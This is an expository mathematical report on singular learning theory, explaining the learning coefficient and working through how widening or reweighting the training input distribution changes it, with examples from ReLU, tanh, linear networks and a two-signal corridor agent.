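# How the range of training inputs changes the complexity that singular learning theory assigns to a learned function

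## What the learning coefficient measures

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory from the late 1990s onward using algebraic geometry.

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters. This is a poor guide for neural networks, because large networks have enough parameters to fit pure noise, yet usually predict well on new data after training. Watanabe replaced the parameter count with the learning coefficient λ. Roughly, λ describes how quickly the volume of good parameters shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. A small λ means that near-perfect parameters are plentiful.

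Mathematicians who work on AI safety care about the learning coefficient, λ, because two networks can fit the same training data but behave differently on new kinds of input, and λ may influence which of the two a learning procedure produces. How much influence it has depends on the fact that λ is defined using an average over the inputs that occur in training.

### The set-up, and where the inputs enter

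In supervised learning, the data consists of pairs (x, y) of an input and an output. Each input x is drawn from a distribution q(x), and its output y is drawn from a conditional distribution q(y|x). The product q(x)q(y|x) is called the true distribution. The learner has no direct access to this distribution, only to n pairs drawn independently from it.

The model is a family p(y|x,w) with one conditional distribution for each parameter w. For a neural network, w is the full list of weights, a point in d-dimensional space. The prior φ(w) is a probability density that fixes how much weight each parameter carries before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

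p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · p(y₁|x₁,w) · … · p(yₙ|xₙ,w)

A Bayesian learner does not pick one w. It predicts with the average of p(y|x,w) over the posterior, the Bayes predictive distribution.

The model describes only the distribution of outputs given inputs. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) writes the joint model as p(y|x,w)q(x), where q(x) is the true input distribution.

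The expected excess loss K(w) is how much worse w predicts than the truth, on average. Formally it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

K(w) = ∫∫ q(y|x) log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x,w) ] q(x) dy dx

Regression makes the formula concrete. Suppose the network computes a function f(x,w), the model adds Gaussian noise of unit variance, and the truth is the network at some parameter w₀, so that y = f(x,w₀) + ξ with ξ the noise. Let Δ = f(x,w₀) − f(x,w) be the gap between the two functions at x. The log ratio inside the integral is then

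½‖Δ + ξ‖² − ½‖ξ‖² = ½‖Δ‖² + Δ·ξ

The noise has mean zero, so the last term drops out on averaging over y. Averaging over x leaves the formula that Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, use for neural networks:

K(w) = ½ ∫ ‖f(x,w) − f(x,w₀)‖² q(x) dx

This is half the squared error, averaged over the input distribution q(x). An input that occurs half the time has weight one half, and the network's output on an input that never occurs doesn't affect the average.

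The true parameters W₀ are those with K(w) = 0, and the problem is realisable if there are any. Murfet and colleagues write W₀ as the set of w for which p(y|x,w) = q(y|x), without saying for which x. This omission is harmless if every input can occur. If some inputs cannot occur, K(w) = 0 is a weaker condition than equality at every x. It requires equality only on the support of q(x), the set of inputs that can occur, and even there it allows exceptions of total probability zero. Two members of W₀ may compute quite different functions off the support.

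### Volume near a perfect fit

Take all parameters whose expected excess loss is at most ε, and let v(ε) be the share of the prior they hold. As ε goes to zero this share shrinks, and for analytic K (one that equals its own power series near each point) and a smooth, positive prior it shrinks in a definite way:

v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and many papers use that name or its abbreviation.

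Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces the definition with two loss functions from very simple models, w² and a²b². For the first, let x be a single number with mean square 2, and let the true function be zero. The model f(x,w) = wx then has K(w) = w². On the interval from −1 to 1, K(w) ≤ ε holds for w between −√ε and √ε. This region has length 2√ε, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the region ten times smaller. Therefore λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

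Now split the slope into a product, f(x;a,b) = abx. The functions the model can compute are the same as before, but K(a,b) = a²b², and this vanishes whenever a = 0 or b = 0. W₀ is a cross made of the two axes. On the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, the region where |ab| ≤ √ε has area

4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

so λ is still 1/2, but a logarithm has appeared and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the crossing. Around a point (a,0) on the axis the good region is a strip of width 2√ε/|a|, which broadens as a approaches zero, and adding up those widths produces the log. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, finds the same pattern for general even powers. When both powers are equal, the multiplicity is 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere on the axes.

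A regular model with d parameters has one true parameter, in the interior of W, and K rises quadratically from it in every direction. The region K(w) ≤ ε is close to an ellipsoid whose half-axes are all proportional to √ε. Its volume scales as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. How steeply K rises affects only the constant c. With d = 2 and K = a² + b², this region fills about 0.008 per cent of the square at ε = 0.0001. With K = a²b², it fills 5.6 per cent at the same ε.

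| K | Shape of W₀ | Volume goes as | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | a point | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | a point | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| a² + b² | a point | ε | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | two crossing lines | ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |
| a²b⁴ | two crossing lines | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |

A parameter that has no effect on K adds nothing to λ, and a parameter with a quadratic effect adds a half. If every parameter is one of these two kinds, 2λ is the number of parameters that affect K. The parameter in the w⁴ row also affects K, but it adds only a quarter because the loss is so flat near its minimum. In a realisable problem whose prior is positive on W₀, λ never exceeds d/2 (Kurumadani, 2024, *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*).

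For more complicated losses, λ and m can be found exactly by resolution of singularities, a theorem of Hironaka's that Watanabe (2022) calls the foundation of the theory in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. It guarantees a change of coordinates w = g(u) after which K is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)⋯u_d^(2k_d). The prior multiplied by the stretching factor of the coordinate change is then |u₁^(h₁)⋯u_d^(h_d)| times something positive. λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. For a²b², no change is necessary, and both coordinates give 1/2. For a² + b², put a = u and b = uv. K becomes u²(1 + v²), the stretching factor is |u|, and the formula gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is d/2 as expected. For a real network, the algebra is usually too difficult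 to carry out.

### Why λ governs Bayesian learning

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, prior included, gives to the data:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) · p(y₁|x₁,w) · … · p(yₙ|xₙ,w) dw

Watanabe's central theorem describes it for large n:

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

Here Sₙ is the true distribution's average log loss on the sample. A rough argument shows where λ comes from. With n data points, a parameter whose expected excess loss is well below 1/n is practically indistinguishable from the true distribution, while parameters with excess loss far above 1/n lose their posterior weight. The remaining parameters have a prior volume of about v(1/n), or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. For a regular model, this penalty is (d/2) log n, the complexity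 term of the Bayesian information criterion.

The penalty determines how the posterior divides its weight among regions of parameter space. Suppose two regions both contain true parameters, one with exponent 1/2 and the other with exponent 1. Leaving constants and multiplicities aside, the first region gets n^(1/2) times as much posterior weight as the second, or 100 times as much at n = 10,000. The two regions fit equally well, but the first contains a larger volume of nearly true parameters.

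The same λ fixes how well the Bayesian learner predicts. Let Gₙ be the expected excess loss of the Bayes predictive distribution on a fresh pair. Then

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + smaller terms

The two results are closely related. Watanabe notes that the average loss on the next data point equals the average rise in free energy from n points to n + 1, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n. Subtracting the two approximations is a way to remember the law, but it doesn't prove it. "Fresh" here means only that the new input is drawn from the same q(x) as the training inputs.

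The law also applies to the posterior average, not to any single fitted network. Murfet and colleagues point out that the best single parameter has an error of C/n, where C is generally larger than λ in singular models. In one of their small ReLU networks (ReLU is the common activation function max(0, x)), the slope of the error against 1/n was 3.1 when they sampled the last two layers from the posterior and 5.3 for the single best-fitting network.

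Both results assume that the samples are independent, K is analytic, the parameter set is closed and bounded, and n is large. They also assume that the problem is either realisable or has "relatively finite variance", which means that all optimal parameters give the same predictions and the fluctuations of the log loss stay in proportion to its mean. Strictly speaking, ReLU networks break the analyticity condition, though Murfet and colleagues got nearly the same estimates from a smooth substitute. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data.

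### λ belongs to a model, a truth and a prior together

λ depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior, so it is not a property of a network architecture alone or of a function alone. The model and the true distribution, which includes q(x), enter the definition through K, and the prior enters through the volume. Changing any of the three may change λ, so widening the range of inputs can change it too.

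The prior is usually the least important of them. If it is smooth and positive around the true parameters, it affects only the constant c. But Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at the singularities, and Watanabe notes that with this prior λ is at least d/2 in singular models.

Lau and colleagues built an example that shows how much hangs on the way a model writes its functions down. Let f₁ be something simple, such as the identity function, and f₂ something complicated, such as a random lookup table. Give the model one parameter between 0 and 1:

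f(x,w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

If f₂ is the truth, the true parameter is w = 0, K behaves like w¹⁶ there, and λ = 1/16. If f₁ is the truth, the true parameter is w = 1, K is quadratic there, and λ = 1/2. The lookup table, f₂, therefore counts as simpler than f₁. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and conjecture that real networks are better behaved. Without further argument, a low λ means that a function is easy for this model to specify, not that it is simple in the everyday sense.

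Murfet and colleagues tested experimentally whether the learning coefficient depends on the true function. They fixed a two-layer ReLU network with 21 parameters, drew inputs uniformly from a square, and used three target functions of increasing complexity, with three, four and five active hidden units. The estimated coefficients were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555, whereas a regular model with 21 parameters would have a coefficient of 10.5. The order agrees with the theory, but the gaps between successive values are smaller than the standard deviations of the first two estimates (0.027 and 0.025), so the trend is weak evidence on its own.

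### The local learning coefficient and its estimate

λ describes a whole learning problem, whereas training ends at one particular parameter w\*. The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ(w\*), is the same exponent for a small ball around w\*, where w\* is a local minimum of the expected loss. The volume in question is that of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds that of w\* by less than ε.

Different true parameters can have different LLCs. For example, if K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, the LLC is 1/2 at w = −1 and 1/4 at w = 1. The learning coefficient of the whole problem is the smallest LLC among the true parameters, here 1/4, because the region that shrinks slowest eventually makes up nearly all of the volume.

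The free energy formula also has a local version. To leading order, a small region around w\* has free energy nLₙ(w\*) + λ(w\*) log n, where Lₙ is the average log loss on the data. A lower coefficient can therefore offset a slightly worse fit. At n = 1,000, an LLC lower by 1 offsets a loss that is higher by about 0.007. At n = 100,000, it offsets only about 0.0001, because the fit term grows with n and the complexity term only with log n.

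To estimate an LLC, researchers perturb the trained network and record how much its loss rises. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) showed how to estimate λ without knowing the true distribution, and Lau and colleagues adapted the method to a single trained network. They sample parameters from a softened posterior proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²), where β = 1/log n flattens the loss and the Gaussian γ term keeps the samples near w\*. They draw these samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), in effect gradient descent on small batches of data with Gaussian noise added at every step. The LLC estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w\*). In a regular model each direction contributes 1/2 to this quantity, for a total of d/2, while flatter directions contribute less.

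Ideal sampling from a bounded neighbourhood would give an asymptotically unbiased estimate, under the usual conditions of the theory. In practice, a Gaussian pull replaces the hard boundary, and Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this substitution works. SGLD also has no convergence guarantee here. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) show in *From Global to Local* that the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and that even a deep linear network (a chain of matrices with no nonlinearity between them) breaks this limit once it has more than one layer.

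The evidence for the method is experimental. Exact coefficients are known for deep linear networks, and in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) recovered them closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. However, they compared LLC estimates at randomly chosen true parameters with the coefficient of the whole problem, and they expected the two to be close but could not be sure they were equal. Hitchcock and Hoogland later tested five samplers on parameters with varying LLCs and got the best results from a version of SGLD that rescales its steps separately in each direction. Most ordinary nonlinear networks have no known exact value to check against, and an estimate at finite precision may differ from the exact LLC.

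### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

Every theorem so far concerns a learner that averages over the posterior. Engineers instead train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a relative of it, which follows one path through parameter space and ends at a single point. SGD may also favour regions with a low coefficient, but this is a hypothesis with only partial evidence. Lau and colleagues say that the LLC's role in inductive bias has been rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it extends to SGD. Levine lists the connection as an open problem.

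Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 picture set, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not be used to distinguish them. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence is a correlation across a few settings of one network, with no exact LLC to calibrate the estimates.

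In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They argue that, under reasonable hyperparameters, the local steady state of this diffusion is effectively a tempered posterior, corrected for which regions SGD can reach. The correction is needed because a Bayesian posterior covers every region the prior allows, however hard it is to reach from the starting point.

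Larsson sees little prior reason to expect SGD to prefer singular solutions, but has worked out a possible mechanism by which it could. Gradient descent with equal noise in all directions and a very small learning rate, started at a parameter with zero training loss, drifts along the set of such parameters. For the loss a⁴b², the line b = 0 has LLC 1/2 and the line a = 0 has LLC 1/4. A path that starts on b = 0 wanders until it meets a = 0, where it gets trapped. The drift generally runs toward parameters with lower LLCs and becomes stronger near them.

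Larsson sets out three limits of the result. It identifies a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove convergence to it. It assumes an analytic loss and noise that is equal in all directions, whereas the noise in real SGD varies with direction. It also concerns the loss on one fixed training set, while λ comes from the expected loss over the input distribution.

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves, without using the posterior, that at any local minimum of an analytic expected loss, the number of directions in which the loss curves upward (the rank of its Hessian matrix) is at most twice the LLC. A low LLC therefore guarantees a low value of this older measure of effective dimension, whatever procedure found the minimum. The inequality does not establish whether SGD tends to find such minima.

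## How widening the training inputs changes the coefficient

The input distribution q(x) affects λ only through the weights it gives to inputs in K(w). Write k(x,w) for the excess loss of parameter w at a single input x, so that

K(w) = ∫ k(x,w) q(x) dx

The function k depends on the model and the truth but not on q, and it is never negative. Most of the results below follow from these two properties.

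We assume for now that the true conditional distribution q(y|x) stays fixed while the inputs change. We also assume that a single parameter w₀ matches the truth on every support under comparison, so the problem is realisable on each one and the minimum of K is always zero. Derivations below without a cited source are original to this report.

Lau and colleagues make the standing assumption that the model's distribution has the same support as the true distribution at every parameter. In supervised learning, this doesn't limit how narrow the range of inputs can be, because the joint model uses the true input distribution q(x).

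### Reweighting the inputs

Take two input distributions q₁ and q₂ whose ratio is bounded above and below. That is, there are positive constants c and C with

c·q₂(x) ≤ q₁(x) ≤ C·q₂(x) for every x

Multiply through by k(x,w), which is never negative, and integrate:

c·K₂(w) ≤ K₁(w) ≤ C·K₂(w)

K₁ and K₂ are therefore zero at the same parameters, so W₀ is the same set for both. The volumes of nearly true parameters are also tied together, since K₂ ≤ ε/C implies K₁ ≤ ε, which in turn implies K₂ ≤ ε/c:

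v₂(ε/C) ≤ v₁(ε) ≤ v₂(ε/c)

Dividing ε by a constant changes ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) only by a constant factor as ε goes to zero, so λ and m are the same under q₁ and q₂. The same argument works inside a small ball around any true parameter, so every LLC on W₀ also stays the same. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) proves the underlying result that two analytic functions have the same threshold and multiplicity if each is at most a constant times the other.

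An image classifier whose training inputs are 99 per cent cats and 1 per cent dogs has the same λ as one trained on equal numbers of each, because the ratio of the two input distributions lies between two positive constants, 0.02 and 1.98. K itself can still differ by a factor of 50 at parameters that go wrong only on dogs, which matters for finite data.

The difference between reweighting an input and removing it also appears in reinforcement learning. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace K with regret, the amount by which a policy's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. Their agent looks for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is in a random cell in a fraction α of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. They observe that the set of optimal parameters is the same for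 every α strictly between 0 and 1. The set is larger at α = 0, because a policy then has to be optimal only for cheese in the corner.

The bounded-ratio argument extends this observation from the set of optima to the coefficient. Moving α from 0.4 to 0.7 makes each cell outside the corner 1.75 times as likely to hold the cheese, and makes the corner about half as likely. If some parameter is optimal from every starting position, the regret is a weighted sum of non-negative shortfalls, one for each start, so the regrets at the two values of α stay within a factor of 2 of each other and have the same λ. The argument doesn't apply between α = 0 and a positive α, because cells outside the corner have probability zero at α = 0 and no constant bounds the ratio.

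### Adding inputs

Half of the bound is enough for an inequality. Suppose only that q₁ ≤ C·q₂. Then K₁ ≤ C·K₂, so every parameter with K₂ ≤ ε also has K₁ ≤ Cε, and

v₂(ε) ≤ v₁(Cε)

The volume under q₂ shrinks at least as fast as the volume under q₁, so λ is at least as large under q₂ as under q₁. Lin gives the general form of this inequality and credits it to Watanabe's 2009 book. If the two coefficients are equal, the multiplicity is at least as large under q₁ as under q₂.

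The inequality is usually applied to a mixture q₂ = (1 − δ)q₁ + δr, where a share δ of the data comes from a new distribution r and the rest from the old distribution q₁. Since q₁ ≤ q₂/(1 − δ), it holds for any δ below 1. Mixing in new inputs can therefore raise λ or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. If the new inputs replace the old ones entirely, there is no general ordering between the two values of λ.

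When there are finitely many inputs and outputs, a true parameter w must satisfy p(y|x,w) = q(y|x) for every output y and every input x that can occur. Lin shows that in finite models λ depends only on the ideal generated by the differences p(y|x,w) − q(y|x), which is the set of all sums of these differences multiplied by analytic functions. Multiplying a difference by a positive number, such as the probability of its input, doesn't change the ideal. Giving positive probability to a previously impossible input adds equations, but λ stays the same if the new differences already belong to the old ideal.

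An example from Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, shows a case where λ does rise. The true network has two ReLU units and computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1)

where x₁ and x₂ are never negative. The second unit is then always off, and it stays off if its weights change slightly, so Aoyagi removes it from the calculation. The other unit has two input weights, a bias and an output weight. Scaling the output weight up and the other three down leaves the function unchanged, which leaves three directions that count and an LLC of 3/2.

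When the inputs cover a bounded region of the plane that also includes points with x₁ + x₂ below −1, the second unit switches on at those points and has three effective directions of its own. The two units are never on together near the true parameter, so K splits into a sum of two parts with separate parameters. The coefficients of such parts add, as Lin and Aoyagi both prove, so the LLC doubles to 3. The formula for the true function is unchanged, but more of its weights now affect the loss.

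Widening the support can also lower the volume exponent. Take a single ramp, f(x,w) = max(0, w − x), with w between 0 and 1, and let the true function be zero, so that w₀ = 0. If x is uniform on [0,1], then K(w) = w³/6 and the exponent is 1/3. If x instead has density x/2 on [0,2], the support is twice as wide, but inputs close to zero are rare, and for small w the network is wrong only on those inputs. Then K(w) = w⁴/48 and the exponent is 1/4. The monotonicity result does not apply here because q₁/q₂ = 2/x is unbounded near zero.

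### When the network is a finite sum of features

For some models it is possible to say exactly which aspect of q(x) matters. Suppose that

f(x,w) = a₁(w)φ₁(x) + … + a_J(w)φ_J(x)

where the φ's are fixed functions of the input, called features, and the parameters affect only the coefficients a_j. Polynomials are of this form, and so are linear networks of any depth. Write e_j(w) = a_j(w) − a_j(w₀) for the error in the j-th coefficient. Substituting into the squared-error formula for K gives

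K(w) = ½ Σ_j Σ_k e_j(w) M_jk e_k(w), with M_jk = ∫ φ_j(x) φ_k(x) q(x) dx

The input distribution now appears only in M, the features' second-moment matrix. For any fixed numbers v₁, …, v_J, the quantity vᵀMv is the average of (v₁φ₁(x) + … + v_Jφ_J(x))² over the input distribution. This average is zero exactly when that combination of features is zero everywhere on the support, except possibly on a set of inputs with total probability zero.

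If only the combination with all v's zero vanishes, every eigenvalue of M is positive. K then lies between two positive multiples of e₁² + … + e_J², so λ is the coefficient of that sum, which does not involve q. If other combinations also vanish, the same bounds hold with the error vector e replaced by its part perpendicular to them. Either way, two input distributions on which the same combinations vanish have the same λ, even if the ratio of their densities is unbounded. The problem the ramp caused therefore cannot arise for these models.

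Aoyagi proves this for polynomials in x when q is continuous and positive on a region of positive volume. No nonzero polynomial vanishes everywhere on such a region, so M is positive definite and the coefficient does not depend on the shape of q. Aoyagi adds that the result extends to analytic functions. The next section covers commonly used activation functions.

Ordinary linear regression is the simplest case. The features are the input coordinates, and λ is half the rank of M, which equals half the dimension of the space that the inputs span. For f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, λ is 1 if the two inputs vary freely, which makes the model regular, and 1/2 if they are always equal, which makes the same model singular. This qualifies Murfet and colleagues' claim that λ depends on the truth for singular models but only on the model and prior for regular ones. The inputs help determine whether a model is regular,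 because regularity requires an invertible Fisher information matrix, and that matrix is an average over q(x).

The moment matrix also shows when further widening stops changing λ. A cubic on the features 1, x, x² and x³ has four free coefficients. If the inputs take only the values −1 and 1, then x³ equals x and x² equals 1, so only two features are distinguishable and λ = 1. A third input value raises λ to 3/2, and a fourth raises it to 2. Four values determine a cubic, so λ stays at 2 if the inputs include a fifth value or range over the whole real line.

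Deep linear networks follow the same pattern, though their coefficients are harder to guess. The exact formula that Furman and Lau used to check their estimates depends on the rank of the true map and the layer widths, including the number of input coordinates. It uses no other information about the inputs and assumes that they span the whole input space. For a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and a true map of zero, the formula gives λ = 3/2, whereas a regular model with the same number of weights, eight, would have λ = 4. If all the inputs lie on one line, a change of coordinates leaves a single effective input, and the formula gives λ = 1.

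*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) leaves out the inputs and takes the data to be noisy observations of a polynomial network's coefficients. K is then the squared length of the coefficient error under some inner product, and the choice of inner product doesn't affect λ. A positive definite M defines such an inner product, so all input distributions rich enough to make M positive definite give the same λ. When M is not positive definite, some nonzero coefficient errors have length zero, which is how a narrow support can lower λ.

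In some models, the inputs don't affect the coefficient. One of Graziani's examples is the network b·aʳ·xʳ, which has a single feature. Its λ is 1/(2r) if the true function is zero and 1/2 otherwise, for any input distribution that isn't concentrated entirely at x = 0.

### Two signals that agree in training

The following example, also constructed here, has two parameters and can be solved completely. An agent in a corridor sees two signals. The signal x₁ is +1 if the right-hand wall is ahead of the agent and −1 if it is behind. The signal x₂ gives the same information about a coin. The network's output is

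f = a²x₁ + c·x₂

and a positive output means a step forward. The prior is uniform, with a between −1 and 1 and c between −1 and 2. Two functions are of interest. "Go right" is f = x₁, which requires a = ±1 and c = 0. "Go to the coin" is f = x₂, which requires a = 0 and c = 1.

Suppose that the coin always lies at the right-hand end during training, so x₁ = x₂. The target is then x₁ and x₂ at once, and the network computes (a² + c)x₁. Because x₁² = 1,

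K = ½(a² + c − 1)²

W₀ is the curve c = 1 − a², which contains "go right", "go to the coin" and every mixture in between. We can find the coefficient by replacing the coordinate c with u = a² + c − 1. This change preserves area and gives K = ½u², which depends on only one coordinate, so the LLC is λ = 1/2 at every point of the curve. Graziani proves more generally that, for polynomial networks, λ = k/2 where the derivative of the map from weights to function has constant rank k. Here the derivative of a² + c is (2a, 1), which has rank 1 everywhere.

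Now let x₁ and x₂ vary independently, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The moment matrix is the identity, and no combination of the two signals vanishes. The labels now have to follow one function or the other, so there are two separate learning problems. If the truth is the coin function,

K = ½a⁴ + ½(c − 1)²

The a⁴ term contributes 1/4 and the quadratic term contributes 1/2. The parameters are separate, so the contributions add and λ = 3/4. If the truth is "go right",

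K = ½(a² − 1)² + ½c²

Near a = 1, the first term is close to 2(a − 1)², which is quadratic, and it is also close to quadratic near a = −1. Each of the two terms contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = 1.

| Training inputs | True function | W₀ | λ | Share of prior with K ≤ 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₂ | either | the curve c = 1 − a² | 1/2 | 0.94% |
| independent | go to the coin | a = 0, c = 1 | 3/4 | 0.098% |
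| independent | go right | a = ±1, c = 0 | 1 | 0.005% |

Both functions become more complex when the inputs widen, as monotonicity allows, but by different amounts. The difference comes from how the model is parametrized, not from what the inputs represent. The coin function needs a coefficient of zero on x₁. That coefficient is a², so a small error in a barely changes the function when a is near zero. If the coin's coefficient were the squared one instead, the values 3/4 and 1 would swap.

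This result doesn't require the signals to be independent. If they conflict with any fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1, the bounded-ratio argument gives the same values, 3/4 and 1. In the limit of infinite data, one conflict per million inputs has the same effect on λ as one in two, although it may take more data for such rare conflicts to have much influence.

### What the posterior does with the curve

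When x₁ = x₂, every point on the curve has coefficient 1/2, so the λ log n term in the free energy is the same for all of them. The difference of 1/4 between the two functions' coefficients under independent signals disappears. We can calculate the posterior directly in this case.

The data consist of signals and outputs y = x₁ + noise. The likelihood depends on a and c only through the sum s = a² + c. As a function of s it is proportional to

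exp(−(n/2)(s − ŝ)²)

where ŝ is the average of y·x₁ over the data, typically within about 1/√n of 1. This is a bell curve of width 1/√n.

We get the posterior for a alone by fixing a and integrating over c. As c runs from −1 to 2, s runs from a² − 1 to a² + 2. For every a, this interval extends at least 1 beyond the point s = 1 on each side. At n = 100 that is about ten widths of the bell curve, so the integral covers nearly all of the curve and is nearly the same for every a. The posterior for a is therefore uniform on [−1, 1], like the prior, up to an error that shrinks exponentially with n. Given a, the posterior for c concentrates around 1 − a² as n grows.

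When a network drawn from this posterior receives a conflicting input, with the wall ahead and the coin behind (x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1), it outputs a² − c, which is close to 2a² − 1. The agent goes right when this output is positive, which happens when |a| is greater than 1/√2, or about 0.707. With a distributed uniformly on [−1, 1], about 29 per cent of networks go right and the other 71 per cent go to the coin. More data of the same kind doesn't change these figures. A Bayesian learner that averages the outputs of all the networks, instead of drawing one, gets about −1/3, a weak move towards the coin.

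The 29 per cent comes from the prior and the way the network is parameterised. If the prior were uniform in a² instead of a, the figure would be 50 per cent, even with the same data, curve and λ.

With independent signals and coin labels, the lowest possible K among parameters that go right on the conflicting input is 1/4, in the limit where a² and c are both 1/2. The posterior probability of going right falls roughly like exp(−n/4), so it is negligible after a hundred examples.

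In this example, the narrower inputs give the lower coefficient but don't determine how the learned function behaves when the signals conflict. With x₁ = x₂, the law E[Gₙ] ≈ λ/n gives an expected excess loss of about 1/(2n), compared with 3/(4n) for the coin function under independent signals. The smaller loss is averaged only over inputs where the signals agree.

### When no parameter matches the truth

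All of this assumes a realisable problem. Murfet and colleagues call that condition critical to the standard results, and they list unrealisable real-world distributions among the open problems for deep learning. If no parameter matches the truth, the relevant quantity is K(w) − K(w\*), the average of k(x,w) − k(x,w\*), where w\* is the best available parameter. The difference is negative at any input where w does better than w\*. Multiplying the input density by factors between c and C then no longer guarantees that the average stays between c and C times its old value, because the positive and negative parts may change by different factors.

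When the model cannot represent the true function exactly, changing the input density can move the best parameter. Suppose we fit a line through the origin, f = wx, to the curve x² on [0,1]. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives w\* = E[x³]/E[x²]. This is (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4 under a uniform density and (2/5)/(1/2) = 4/5 under the density 2x, which favours large inputs. The best parameter can move even when the ratio of the new density to the uniform one is bounded away from zero, which is not true of 2x because it vanishes at zero. For example, the density 1/2 + x stays between half and one and a half times the uniform density, and it gives w\* = 0.78. In the realisable case, this kind of reweighting would leave every true parameter where it was.

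In that example λ is 1/2 each time, because K is quadratic around each best slope. λ also changes with the input density if the slope is written as a square, f = a²x, and the target is x² − ¾x. The best slope is then E[x³]/E[x²] − 3/4. Under the uniform density this is zero, so K exceeds its minimum by a⁴/6 and λ = 1/4. Under the density 1/2 + x the best slope is 0.03, and the best parameters are a = ±0.17. K is quadratic around each of them, so λ = 1/2, twice its value under the uniform density, even though the inputs are the same and the reweighting is bounded.

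The theory still applies to each of these problems separately, but the comparison between the two input distributions fails. The theory applies because each problem has relatively finite variance, a condition that Furman and Lau point out always holds for realisable problems.

Widening the inputs can make the target function unrealisable. If x takes only the values 0 and 1, then x² = x, so the line wx with w = 1 fits x² perfectly. If the inputs are spread evenly over [0,1], no line through the origin fits x² exactly, and the smallest achievable K rises from zero to 1/160. This adds n/160 to the free energy, which for large n outweighs any change in λ log n.

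## When two networks can agree on every training input and differ elsewhere

A parameter belongs to W0 if its network matches the true function on the support. Sometimes this also determines the network's output on every other input. For a tanh network, the outputs on any interval, however short, determine the outputs everywhere else, whereas ReLU networks that agree on the same interval can still differ widely outside it.

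### Networks that are analytic in the input

The tanh function is analytic, and so is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. Sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so a network built from tanh or GELU is an analytic function of its input x.

The identity theorem applies to such functions. If two analytic functions on a connected domain agree on a non-empty open set, they agree on the whole domain. Let g be their difference, and let S be the set of points where g and all its derivatives are zero. S is non-empty because it contains the open set on which the functions agree. It is closed because the derivatives are continuous, and open because the power series of g around each point of S is zero. A non-empty subset of a connected domain that is both open and closed must be the whole domain, so g is zero everywhere.

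K(w) = 0 allows disagreement on a set of inputs with probability zero, but continuity rules out any disagreement on the support. The inputs where two continuous functions agree form a closed set, and any closed set of probability one contains the support. So if the support contains an open set, all members of W0 compute the same function everywhere, and W0 is the same for every such support.

The losses w² and w⁴ have the same W0 but different λ, so an equal W0 does not guarantee an equal λ. For finite sums of features, the moment matrix was enough to decide whether λ is the same. A tanh network is an infinite sum of powers of x, but finitely many of its coefficients control all the others.

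Two hidden units are enough to see this. Let the true function be zero, and let

f(x,w) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x)

Expanding in powers of x gives

f = p₁x − (1/3)p₃x³ + (2/15)p₅x⁵ − …, where p_k = a₁b₁^k + a₂b₂^k

The p's are coefficient functions, which depend on the parameters and not on x. All of them must be zero for f to be zero, which looks like infinitely many equations. However,

p₅ = (b₁² + b₂²)p₃ − b₁²b₂²p₁

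and the same rule gives p₇ from p₅ and p₃, and so on. In algebraic terms, p₁ and p₃ generate the ideal of all the coefficient functions.

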